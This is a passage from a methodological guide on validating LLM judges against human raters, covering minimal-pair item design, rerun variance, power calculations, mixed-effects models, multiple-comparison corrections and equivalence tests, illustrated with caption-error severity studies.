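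The researchers next compared the systems in pairs. For each pair, they repeatedly drew random samples of the stories and checked how often each system won. If one system was better with 95% confidence, they recorded it as the winner. Otherwise, they recorded no clear difference. They did this once with the human ratings and once with each metric, then measured how well the two sets of results agreed. BaryScore and DepthScore were "very unsuited" to the task. The best metrics were S3 and ROUGE-WE-3, though neither had ranked in the top three for any criterion by correlation across systems. The agreement score combines missed differences with spurious ones, so it doesn't show which mistake the two metrics made.

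Some decisions also depend on how large a real difference is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* reports that the human rater and the judge both found tidied listings more useful than raw ones, but their scores differed mainly for the raw listings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human gave raw listings an average of 3.0 and the judge gave them 1.3. For tidied listings, the averages were 4.25 and 4.75. Someone deciding whether tidying is worthwhile would therefore see an improvement of 1.25 points in the human's scores but 3.45 points in the judge's.

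### Where an order is enough

If a team only wants a list of faults with the worst first, a correct order may be all it needs. Mistakes in such a list often matter little, because the faults that are easiest to confuse tend to be close in severity. The text condition of the caption experiment is a partial exception. None of the four models separated colour errors from age errors there, although the students scored them 12.5 points apart. Doubao's scores in that condition still firmly support putting gender errors first, because the next error scored 17.9 points higher.

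Severity is rarely the only consideration, though. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that a captioning system should weigh how useful a detail is against the risk of getting it wrong and the harm an error would do. Whether to mention a shirt's colour then depends on how bad a colour error is, and knowing that it is worse than an age error isn't enough to decide. Likewise, a team that wants to fix the faults doing the most total damage must multiply each fault's severity by its frequency, which requires a number for severity rather than a rank.

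The order alone can also settle some comparisons between mixtures of errors. Suppose half of system A's errors are gender errors and half are colour errors, while half of system B's are colour errors and half are clothing-type errors. Every rater with the students' order will score B higher, however uneven the scale, because B has the mildest errors in place of the worst ones. To check other pairs, a developer can add up each system's share of errors, starting with the most severe type. If one system's running total is never higher than the other's, and is lower at least once, that system scores higher on every scale with the same order. Neither system in the earlier example passes this check, because the mixed system's total is higher than the colour-only system's after gender errors (50% against 0%) but lower after colour errors (50% against 100%).

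Choosing the best of several outputs also requires only the right order. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is used. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this purpose.

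In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, developers adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow, even when the ranking is perfect, if the answers the language model is likely to write have scores that are too close together. Their lower bound on training time doubles when the variance of those scores falls by a factor of eight.

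They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model to stand in for human preferences. They built one reward model that kept the stand-in's ranking exactly but separated the answers less. Five others separated the language model's own answers more but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. They rescaled all the reward models to a common range, so the first one's weaker separation was not simply due to a uniformly compressed scale. Training with the perfectly ranked scores improved the language model more slowly than training with less accurate ones. This advantage may not last, because long training on inaccurate scores can eventually make answers worse by the standard the scores were meant to represent.

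## Designing the comparison: items, raters and repeated runs

To measure a judge's resolution, an evaluator needs scores in which the difference between two categories stands out from everything else that affects a score. This depends mostly on choices the evaluator makes before collecting any ratings: which errors to include, how to build the items, and how many items, raters and runs to use. The number of items is the easiest to get wrong, because an evaluator can cheaply rerun a judge on the same items and get what looks like a large dataset.

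### Choosing the errors and building the items

The categories should be ones the judge will have to tell apart in use. Van Miltenburg and colleagues chose errors that captioning systems commonly make. A developer can narrow the choice further to errors whose relative severity would change a decision. A short list is easier to test, since ten categories would give 45 pairs to compare.

Two versions of an item that differ in one respect form a minimal pair. In the strongest design, each source item, such as a photograph with its correct caption, appears exactly once in every category. Some photographs get low scores whatever the error, perhaps because the scene is cluttered. This effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the score of a photograph's colour-error caption from the score of its age-error caption.

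Each change should have only one reading. The tennis player in the 2020 study wears a yellow shirt and black shorts, so a caption that mentions "yellow shorts" could be wrong about either the colour or the garment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by picking photographs in which every garment had a single colour and no two shared one. They also used only blatant errors, to limit variation within each category. Where a category has natural subtypes, such as adults described as children and children described as adults, the evaluator should balance them.

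People should then check that each version contains the intended error and no other. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models could do this job. They used pairs of sentences, one meant to be grammatical and one not, for which panels of speakers had already chosen the better sentence. Models making the same choice caught only 9% to 20% of the English pairs whose label people had rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. The models also flagged many pairs that people had accepted. Other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the accepted pairs that the study's main filter flagged than on those it passed. Filtering a test of automated raters this way would probably remove some of the items on which they fail.

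Each source item also needs a version without an error. Raters in the two caption studies did not score any such versions, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o, which gave gender errors an average of 70 points in the text condition, detected the errors but penalised them lightly, or missed some of them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) adds harmless edits, such as paraphrases and layout changes, that should leave a score unchanged. If a paraphrase lowers the score as much as a colour error does, the judge's scores may depend on the wording.

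A series of items with the same error at increasing severity also helps. *BabelJudge* (2026) creates such series automatically with an adjustable severity setting, which determines, for example, what fraction of a text's sentences to cut from the end. For captions, a writer could name colours further and further from the true one. The order of severity is then known in advance. A judge that fails to separate colour errors from age errors may weigh them differently from people, but different weighting can hardly explain a failure to separate a slightly wrong colour from a very wrong one. People still need to rate the series, because its steps may be too fine for them as well. In *ERRORQUAKE*'s pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine severity levels.

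### Giving people and the judge the same task

People and the judge should see the same material, follow the same instructions and use the same scale. Sun and colleagues gave the models and the students different instructions, which could explain some of the disagreement between them.

However, giving people and models equal conditions can require different settings, because a model that must reply at once can agree with people much less than it would if it could reason first. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students and three models whether given answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. When the models had to reply at once, their kappa with the students was 0.065, barely above chance. When they could reason first, kappa rose to 0.481 and their accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, close to the students' 84%.

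The evaluator should randomise the order of items separately for each rater. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) did this for both people and models, presenting one question at a time. An automated judge should get each item in a fresh request, so that its earlier scores cannot influence later ones. People remember earlier items, and someone who rates four faulty captions of the same photograph will soon notice what is changing. One remedy is to show each person only one caption per photograph and rotate the versions across the panel. The effect of the photograph then cancels across the panel instead of within each person's ratings, so this design needs more raters. If the judge compares two outputs side by side, the evaluator should present them in both orders, because models often keep choosing the same position after the texts are swapped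 (Li, 2025, *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*).

The judge also has to stay the same throughout the study. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on a scale of 1,000, and the provider withdrew another model midway. An evaluator can guard against such changes by recording the exact version and rescoring a fixed set of items at intervals. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes with a probability of at least 86%, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100.

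Finally, before collecting any scores, the evaluator should write down the pairs to compare, the rules for excluding data, the significance test and the smallest difference that matters. Tang and Qu did this. Their rules required the best model to do worse than a panel of three people by a margin whose confidence interval excluded zero. The model did worse, but speakers had rejected only 19 of the English labels and the interval included zero, so Tang and Qu reported a "weak pass" instead of looking for a more favourable test.

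### Why reruns are not new items

The scores in a judge test come from several samples. The evaluator samples items from all the captions that might contain an error, runs from all the scores the judge might give the same caption, and, for the human panel, raters from all the people whose opinion counts. Each sample adds uncertainty, and enlarging one does little to reduce the uncertainty from the others.

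How much the choice of items matters depends on what the comparison is meant to show. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider population. A developer who wants to use a judge on future captions needs a result that applies to the wider population.

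Pseudoreplication is the error of treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence. *GYROval* (2026) traces the idea to the ecologist Hurlbert and notes that researchers make the same error when they pool repeated answers from language models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every rerun of a test gives exactly the same answers. The reruns add no information, but an analyst who counts each one as new data can make the p-value arbitrarily small. Paraphrases have a similar problem, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit. It estimates that counting rows separately in one of its analyses would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

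### The standard error of a difference

For minimal pairs, the variance of the difference between two category means is:

item variance ÷ items + 2 × run variance ÷ (items × runs)

Here, item variance is how much the true gap between the two categories varies across source items. A colour error may be 20 points worse than an age error in one photograph and 5 points better in another. Run variance is how much the judge's score varies when it scores the same caption again, and it counts twice because each difference involves two captions. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum.

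Suppose the item standard deviation is 12 points and the run standard deviation is 4, so the variances are 144 and 16. With eight items and three runs, the variance of the estimated difference is 144/8 + (2 × 16)/24, or 19.3, and its standard error is 4.4 points. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power at the 5% significance level is about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 12 points.

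| Items | Runs | Scores per category | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 3 | 96 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Sun and colleagues tested each model in each condition on eight items with three runs. Increasing the runs to 25 would lower the smallest detectable difference by less than half a point. Keeping three runs but using 32 items would halve it, with fewer than half as many scores as the 25-run design. Even infinitely many runs on eight items would leave a standard error of 4.2, because more runs do not reduce the error that comes from having only eight items.

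An analyst who treated the 200 differences from eight items and 25 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.9, when the true one is 4.3. If the two categories were equally severe on average, the analyst would find a significant difference about two times in three. For each source item, the analyst can instead average the runs within each category and subtract one average from the other. This leaves eight differences, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of eight is the correct standard error.

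The formula also shows how much minimal pairs reduce the standard error. Suppose the judge's average score for a photograph's captions also varies between photographs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Using eight different photographs for each category would then give a standard error of 8.7, compared with 4.4 when every category uses the same eight.

### How many times to run the judge

Reruns help more when a judge's scores vary more from run to run, and recent measurements of that variation differ widely. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compared repeated scores from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The variance was 16.7 between runs and 333 between items, so two runs gave about as much information as 1.02 independent ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 45%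 of the variance came from reruns of the same question. Even then, unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error of an average score by only about a quarter compared with a single run.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using programming problems, which 16 models each attempted five times. Rerunning could narrow a confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for drawing conclusions about new problems. The team scored the programs by running them, without a judge, and used a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. Reruns can help more in other settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question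 cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between runs but does not always eliminate it. In Sunkavalli's study, it removed between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the judge. The evaluator should test the judge at the temperature that will be used in practice.

Two or three runs are a sensible default. Zhou and colleagues found that this is enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from runs, which is impossible with a single run. For a fixed budget, they give the most efficient number of runs as √[(run variance × cost per item) / (item variance × cost per run)]. In the example above, three runs would be ideal if a source item cost about 40 times as much as scoring one pair of captions. Handmade captions may well cost more than that, but the gain from extra runs would still be small.

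Averaging more runs from one judge gives a more precise estimate of the score that judge tends to give, but it doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors. Sunkavalli found that differences in how judges scored particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, almost twice the 7.8% from reruns.

Prompt wording is another source of variation that reruns miss. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small pilot study that varies the prompt and the judge as well as the items. On a set of 141 responses to safety tests, using three prompts and three judges was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many ratings as a single prompt and judge. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times was projected to gain only another 5%, with 120 times as many ratings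 as the single prompt and judge. Someone validating one particular judge doesn't need the extra judges, but should try a few wordings of the prompt that all ask for the same thing. In another of Messing's tests, on multiple-choice questions, prompt wording explained under 3% of the variance in the estimate, but it would have explained 70% if he had kept a prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer.

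### The smallest difference worth detecting

The number of items required depends on the smallest difference the evaluator needs to detect. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises choosing this difference in advance, based on what would matter in practice. For instance, a developer might decide to fix colour errors before age errors only if people rate the colour errors at least 10 points worse. If there is no such decision to base the difference on, the evaluator can use the human results. The smallest significant difference within a single condition for Sun and colleagues' students was 7.5 points, so a judge meant to replace them in that condition should be able to detect a difference of about that size.

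The evaluator then has to convert the target to the judge's scale. If a pilot suggests that the judge's means span half the range of the human means, a 10-point difference on the human scale corresponds to about 5 points on the judge's. Without this step, the evaluator would use far too few items for the judges that compress the scale most.

The number of items needed is (2.8 / target difference)² × (item variance + 2 × run variance / number of runs). With the variances above and three runs, a target of 10 points needs 13 items, and a target of 5 needs 49. These figures are slightly optimistic because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes a large sample. For eight items it should be about 3.3, which raises the smallest detectable difference in the table from 12.3 to about 14. Correcting for six comparisons raises the smallest detectable difference further. With 32 items, the strictest common correction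 raises it from 6.2 to about 7.6.

The variances have to come from a pilot, which should not be too small. If eight items give a standard deviation of 12, its 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 24, so the required number of items is uncertain by a factor of nine. With 30 items, the interval is about 10 to 16. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin for this uncertainty. An evaluator can also take repeated random samples of different sizes from the pilot data to see how the standard error falls, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) did to check the size of its experiments. This assumes that the final study will have the same variability as the pilot, which could be false if the prompt changes.

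Published rules of thumb are a useful check on the number of items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100. Because that test has a different purpose from a comparison of categories, the figure cannot replace a power calculation.

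The calculation also helps to interpret a null result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories carry over between language models, found a non-significant difference of 0.009. The smallest difference it could detect was 0.033, and detecting one of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as much data. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a difference of 0.009 exists.

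### How many people to recruit

For a human panel in which everyone rates every item, the variance of a difference has an extra term:

item variance ÷ items + rater variance ÷ raters + 2 × residual variance ÷ (items × raters)

Rater variance is how much people differ in the size of the gap they see between the two categories. A rater who scores everything low doesn't add to it, because the low scores cancel when the evaluator subtracts one category from the other. Residual variance is the unexplained variation in a single rating.

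The 2020 caption study offers a rough guide to the last two terms. Its published test results imply that the average gap between two error types, over seven photographs, varied across raters with a standard deviation of 15 to 21 points, depending on the pair. If 18 is typical and the item standard deviation is 12, as in the judge example, the evaluator would need about 40 raters to detect a difference of 10 points with 32 photographs. With eight photographs, no number of raters would be enough, because the item term alone exceeds the maximum variance for detecting that difference.

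Sun and colleagues used a power calculation to set the number of participants, but not the number of photographs. The tests in the 2020 study averaged over the photographs before comparing raters, so strictly their results apply only to those seven photographs. For this reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants. Different photographs may also explain part of the change in the human order between 2020 and 2025.

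If the evaluator also wants to correlate scores item by item, the reliability of each item's average rating matters. *PainterBench* (2026) calculates the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75 as 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up, where r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. For ratings of creativity in drawings, r was 0.39, so each item needed five raters. Reaching 0.90 takes more raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of word meaning, estimated that this would take about 14 per item for words out of context and 25 to 29 for words in context.

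Simulations suggest that studies often recruit too few raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) compared pairs of models against human ratings and found that, for one common measure of error, even a test with 1,000 items required at least 25 raters per item. With a measure that counted wins, adding items helped more than adding raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset once the simulation gave each rater consistent habits across items.

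Raters should resemble the people whose judgement the automated judge will replace. Captions, for example, often serve blind and visually impaired people, but van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that their results apply only to raters with normal vision. Ideally, an evaluator should recruit enough raters to form two panels, so that the disagreement between people can serve as a standard for the automated judge.

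### How design mistakes show in the data

Many of these mistakes leave traces that an evaluator can look for before testing any differences.

| Mistake | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Too few items | Leaving out one source item changes which differences are significant |
| Too few raters | Two random halves of the panel give clearly different gaps between categories |
| Reruns counted as items | Standard errors keep falling as runs increase, but a new set of items gives different results |
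| Ambiguous or mixed errors | Scores within one category fall into two clusters |
| Errors all blatant or all trivial | Scores from both people and the judge pile up at one end of the scale |
| Different instructions | The judge's scores move when it receives the raters' instructions |
| Fixed order | Scores drift from the beginning of a session to the end |
| Judge updated during the study | Scores for the repeated set of items jump between dates |
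| Analysis chosen afterwards | A result disappears under an equally reasonable exclusion rule |

The scores for the other versions can look normal even when the error-free version is missing, so the evaluator has to include it from the start.

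## Testing the differences pair by pair

For each rater and each pair of categories, the analyst has to decide whether the difference in mean score is larger than chance would produce. The guide to emmeans, a package for the statistics program R, gives three steps: fit a model to the scores, estimate the category means from it, and compare the means. It warns that a bad model will probably give misleading results, however carefully the analyst does the other steps.

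### Fitting the model

The usual choice is the mixed-effects model that Sun and colleagues used. It has two kinds of effect, which *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) distinguishes by how completely a study observes them. A fixed effect covers every level of interest, such as the four error types. A random effect covers levels that the study only samples, such as photographs or raters. For a human panel, the simplest version is:

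score = category mean + photograph effect + rater effect + residual

The photograph and rater effects here are random intercepts, which shift all of a photograph's or a rater's scores up or down by the same amount. These shifts can be large. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), where people rated teams' creative proposals, differences in severity between raters accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between teams for 10%. If everyone rates every category, such shifts cancel out of the comparisons.

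A model with only random intercepts treats the gap between, say, colour and age errors as the same in every photograph and for every rater. Adding random slopes lets the gap vary. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) includes random intercepts and slopes for both raters and items in its models of human ratings.

Leaving the slopes out can make standard errors far too small. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four language models score treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients. Recommendations written with the help of reference documents scored 13.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 13.50 to 13.71). If the true gap varied between patients with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the standard error with 16 patients would be 0.5, about nine times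 what that interval implies. The interval therefore describes these 16 patients much better than future ones.

Sun and colleagues probably left out the random slopes too. Their three published comparisons with age errors all have the same standard error, 2.1 points for the students and 3.5 for Doubao, as they would in a model with only random intercepts. Doubao's p-values also fit a test that treats nearly all of its 192 scores as independent, although the scores came from 64 stimuli scored three times each. In the extreme case where reruns always gave the same score, the correct standard errors could be nearly twice as large. With errors that large, Doubao would keep its three significant differences in the text condition, but GPT-4o would keep only one of its five.

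The students' standard error may be too small as well. If the gap varied as much among students as among the 2020 volunteers, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, the standard error for 25 students would be 3.6 points. The students' smallest significant difference, 7.5 points, would then no longer be significant. Tests that use the published standard errors therefore probably count too many differences as significant for both raters.

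The analyst should choose the random effects in advance, because they can change whether a result is significant. In a study of sleep and false memory, Mak and colleagues included an inappropriate random slope. When a correction removed it, the p-value of the key result rose from 0.041 to 0.064.

The category means are calculated from the fitted coefficients, which software usually prints as the mean of one reference group and adjustments to it. For Doubao, the reference group is age errors judged from the image, with a mean of 39.2. To get the mean for gender errors judged from text, the analyst adds −13.8 for gender, 27.1 for text and −8.3 for the combination of the two, which gives 44.2.

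### Choosing the test

If a judge has scored every photograph in every category, the analyst can skip the mixed model, average the runs, take one difference per photograph and run a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) report in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that, among tests that assume a particular distribution, this is the most common in machine translation. They also compared paired and unpaired designs on six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition, and found that pairing was generally more efficient, although theory doesn't guarantee it.

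The t-test assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, or numerous enough that their mean is. With few photographs and skewed differences, a paired permutation test is often safer. If two categories are equally severe, a difference of +10 in one photograph could just as easily have been −10. The analyst flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the mean is at least as extreme as the observed one. Gao and colleagues note that the test still requires the differences to be symmetrically distributed.

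Eight photographs allow 2⁸, or 256, combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. That is just below 0.0083, the strictest threshold for six tests. With seven photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, so no difference could pass that threshold, however large.

A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the photographs with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results estimates the uncertainty. The method is useful for quantities without a simple standard error, such as a rank correlation or the number of false ties. Each resampled photograph has to keep all its captions and runs, and for a human panel the analyst should resample raters too. With only eight photographs, a simple bootstrap interval is typically about a fifth too narrow, so the t-test is better for a plain difference in means.

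A mixed model is the better choice for a panel in which both people and photographs vary, especially if each person saw only some of the captions. For scores on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends an ordered logistic model. Like the many-facet Rasch model, it doesn't treat the steps between scores as equal.

### Correcting for six tests

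If all four categories were equally severe, six uncorrected tests at the 5% level would find at least one significant difference about 20% of the time. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a brain imaging case in which researchers ran thousands of uncorrected tests and found activity in a dead salmon. The activity disappeared when they applied a standard correction.

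Most corrections for pairwise tests keep the chance of any false alarm across the whole set to 5% or less. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with six tests the threshold for each is 0.0083.

Tukey's method uses the fact that the six pairs share only four means. It calculates how far apart the highest and lowest of four means would fall by chance if the true means were equal. According to notes from the University of Idaho, this treats every comparison as if the analyst had searched the data for the most different pair. For four categories and a large sample, a difference has to be about 2.6 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Doubao's standard error is 3.52 points, so its threshold is about 9.1 points.

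Holm's method works with any set of p-values. The analyst sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and declares that comparison and all remaining ones non-significant. The thresholds can rise because each difference already accepted as real leaves one fewer test that could produce a false alarm. Holm's method never finds fewer significant differences than Bonferroni's.

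Doubao's scores in the text condition show how this works. The published table of differences has no standard errors, but dividing an estimate by its t-value gives its standard error, as *Ten circumstances and solutions for finding the sample mean and standard deviation* explains. In the image condition, Doubao's difference between colour and age errors was 10.417 points, with a t-value of 2.957, so the standard error is 3.52. The standard error is the same in the text condition.

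| Pair | Difference | t | p | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type − gender | 25.4 | 7.2 | < 0.00001 | 0.0083 | yes |
| Age − gender | 22.1 | 6.3 | < 0.00001 | 0.0100 | yes |
| Colour − gender | 17.9 | 5.1 | < 0.00001 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Type − colour | 7.5 | 2.1 | 0.03 | 0.0167 | no, stop here |
| Age − colour | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | – | no |
| Type − age | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | – | no |

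The difference between clothing-type and colour errors is significant before the Holm correction but not after it. Its adjusted p-value is about 0.10, which is the raw value multiplied by three, the number of tests remaining. The other two differences would not be significant even without the correction.

The choice of correction also affects the comparison between Doubao and GPT-4o. In the text condition, GPT-4o's fourth and fifth largest differences were 7.9 and 7.7 points, with p-values of about 0.013 and 0.016. Both p-values are below Holm's thresholds, which rise to 0.0167 and 0.025 at those steps. Tukey's method would require a difference of about 8.2 points, so neither would be significant. GPT-4o would then make three correct decisions in the text condition instead of five, the same number as Doubao.

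The analyst also has to decide which tests to correct as one set. The significance marks that Sun and colleagues published are consistent with correcting the six pairs in each condition as a separate set. If they had corrected all 12 tests together, Doubao's difference between clothing-type and gender errors in the image condition would no longer have been significant. According to the guide to emmeans, Tukey's method is valid within each condition but not for the combined set.

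Holm's method identifies which differences are significant but, as Spotify's *holm correction* page explains, doesn't provide confidence intervals that hold for all the pairs at once. Tukey's method does, and for Doubao each interval is the difference plus or minus 9.1 points.

### Showing that two categories are equal

A non-significant difference is not evidence that two categories are equal, but Sun and colleagues treat it as if it were when they write that Doubao "tends to judge different types of errors as equally severe".

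Evidence that two categories are equal requires an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The analyst then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is above the lower limit and below the upper one. If both are significant at the 5% level, the categories are equivalent within that margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer.

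*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used pairs of answers meant to differ in style but not in quality. To check this, its researchers had people compare 250 pairs for each of two kinds of bias, on a scale where 3 meant equal. None of the eight averages differed significantly from 3, but a small sample could have produced that result. All eight also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30, which is much stronger evidence that the answers were about equal in quality.

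The result can depend heavily on the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale, which fits within its margin of 0.25 but would not have fit within a margin of 0.20. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations, and also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets the margin as a fraction of the usual variation between people.

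For the caption study, one reasonable margin is again the students' smallest significant difference, 7.5 points, scaled to the range of each judge's means. In the text condition, Doubao's means span about three quarters of the students' range and GPT-4o's about half, so their margins are 5.7 and 3.8 points.

| Rater and condition | Pair | Difference | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
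| Students, image | Type − age | 0.6 | −2.8 to 4.0 | ±7.5 | yes |
| Doubao, text | Type − age | 3.3 | −2.5 to 9.1 | ±5.7 | not shown |
| Doubao, text | Age − colour | 4.2 | −1.6 to 10.0 | ±5.7 | not shown |
| GPT-4o, text | Age − colour | −1.3 | −6.5 to 4.0 | ±3.8 | not shown |

The students treated clothing-type and age errors as about equally severe when they saw the image. Doubao's results are inconclusive because its intervals include both zero and differences large enough to matter. A study would need about 27 photographs instead of eight to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 5.7 points if the true difference were zero. GPT-4o's result depends on whether the margin is converted, since its interval would fit inside the unconverted margin of 7.5 points.

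Dubois and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which the analyst checks whether the whole credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) falls within a "region of practical equivalence". A common region is −0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations, which is much stricter than the margins above and would require far more data.

### Testing whether the judge differs from people

If a difference is significant for the panel but not for the judge, that doesn't show that the two raters disagree about the pair, because neither test compared the raters. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in a 2005 blog post, *the difference*, that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" isn't necessarily significant itself. His later post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) describes two identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.005 and the other 0.2. The first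 looks like strong evidence and the second like none, but the results are only 1.53 standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either result, so a direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.28.

The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affected males and females differently. Only 29% of the relevant analyses tested this directly. The most common alternative was to note that one sex had a p-value below 0.05 and the other did not.

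The direct test is for an interaction between rater and category, meaning that the gap between two categories depends on who scores them. For one pair:

z = (human gap − judge's gap) / √(human standard error² + judge's standard error²)

In the text condition, the students rated clothing-type errors 20.9 points higher than colour errors, and Doubao rated them 7.5 points higher. These gaps differ by 13.4 points, with a standard error of √(2.08² + 3.52²), or 4.1. So z is 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the gaps differ in raw points.

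Doubao's other false ties in the text condition are less clear. The students' gap between age and colour errors was 8.3 points larger than Doubao's (p = 0.04 before correction), and their gap between clothing-type and age errors was 5.1 points larger (p = 0.21). Their gap between clothing-type and gender errors was also 8.3 points larger, but the difference between those two categories was significant for both raters, so Doubao's decision counts as correct. After Holm's correction for six pairs, only the disagreement about clothing-type and colour errors remains significant. A joint test of all four categories gives a p-value of about 0.01, so Doubao's overall pattern probably differs from the students'.

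The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent, but people and judges usually score the same captions. An analyst with the original data can do better by subtracting the judge's gap from the panel's average gap for each photograph and running a paired t-test on the differences. This accounts for photographs in which both the panel and the judge see an unusually large or small gap. To generalise to other raters, the analyst can fit a single mixed model to all the scores and include random slopes for people as well.

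Raw points may also be the wrong unit, since a judge that uses half the scale will have smaller gaps even if it spaces the categories in the same proportions as people do. One solution is to stretch the judge's scores so that its category means span the same range as the panel's. Another is to divide each rater's gaps by the standard deviation of its individual scores, after removing category and intercept effects. Stretching tests whether the judge's relative spacing matches people's, while dividing by the standard deviation tests whether the judge separates the categories as clearly as people do, relative to each rater's noise.

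| Judge and pair, text condition | p, raw points | p, stretched scale | p, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, type − colour | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Doubao, age − colour | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Doubao, type − age | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, age − colour | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These p-values are uncorrected and ignore uncertainty in the scaling. Even so, the evidence that Doubao differs from the students on clothing-type and colour errors weakens considerably after rescaling. Doubao's scores vary less around the category means than the students' do, with a standard deviation of about 12 points against 21. Its 7.5-point gap between the two categories is 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 for the students. With only 24 scores per category, there is too little data to show that those figures differ. GPT-4o's disagreement with the students about colour holds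 up better on all three scales.

Some interactions depend on the measurement scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* notes that an order-preserving change of scale can remove any interaction in which both groups keep the same order, as Doubao and the students did in the text condition. No such change can remove GPT-4o's reversal of colour and age errors, but the reversal is 1.3 points, which is too small to show that it is real.

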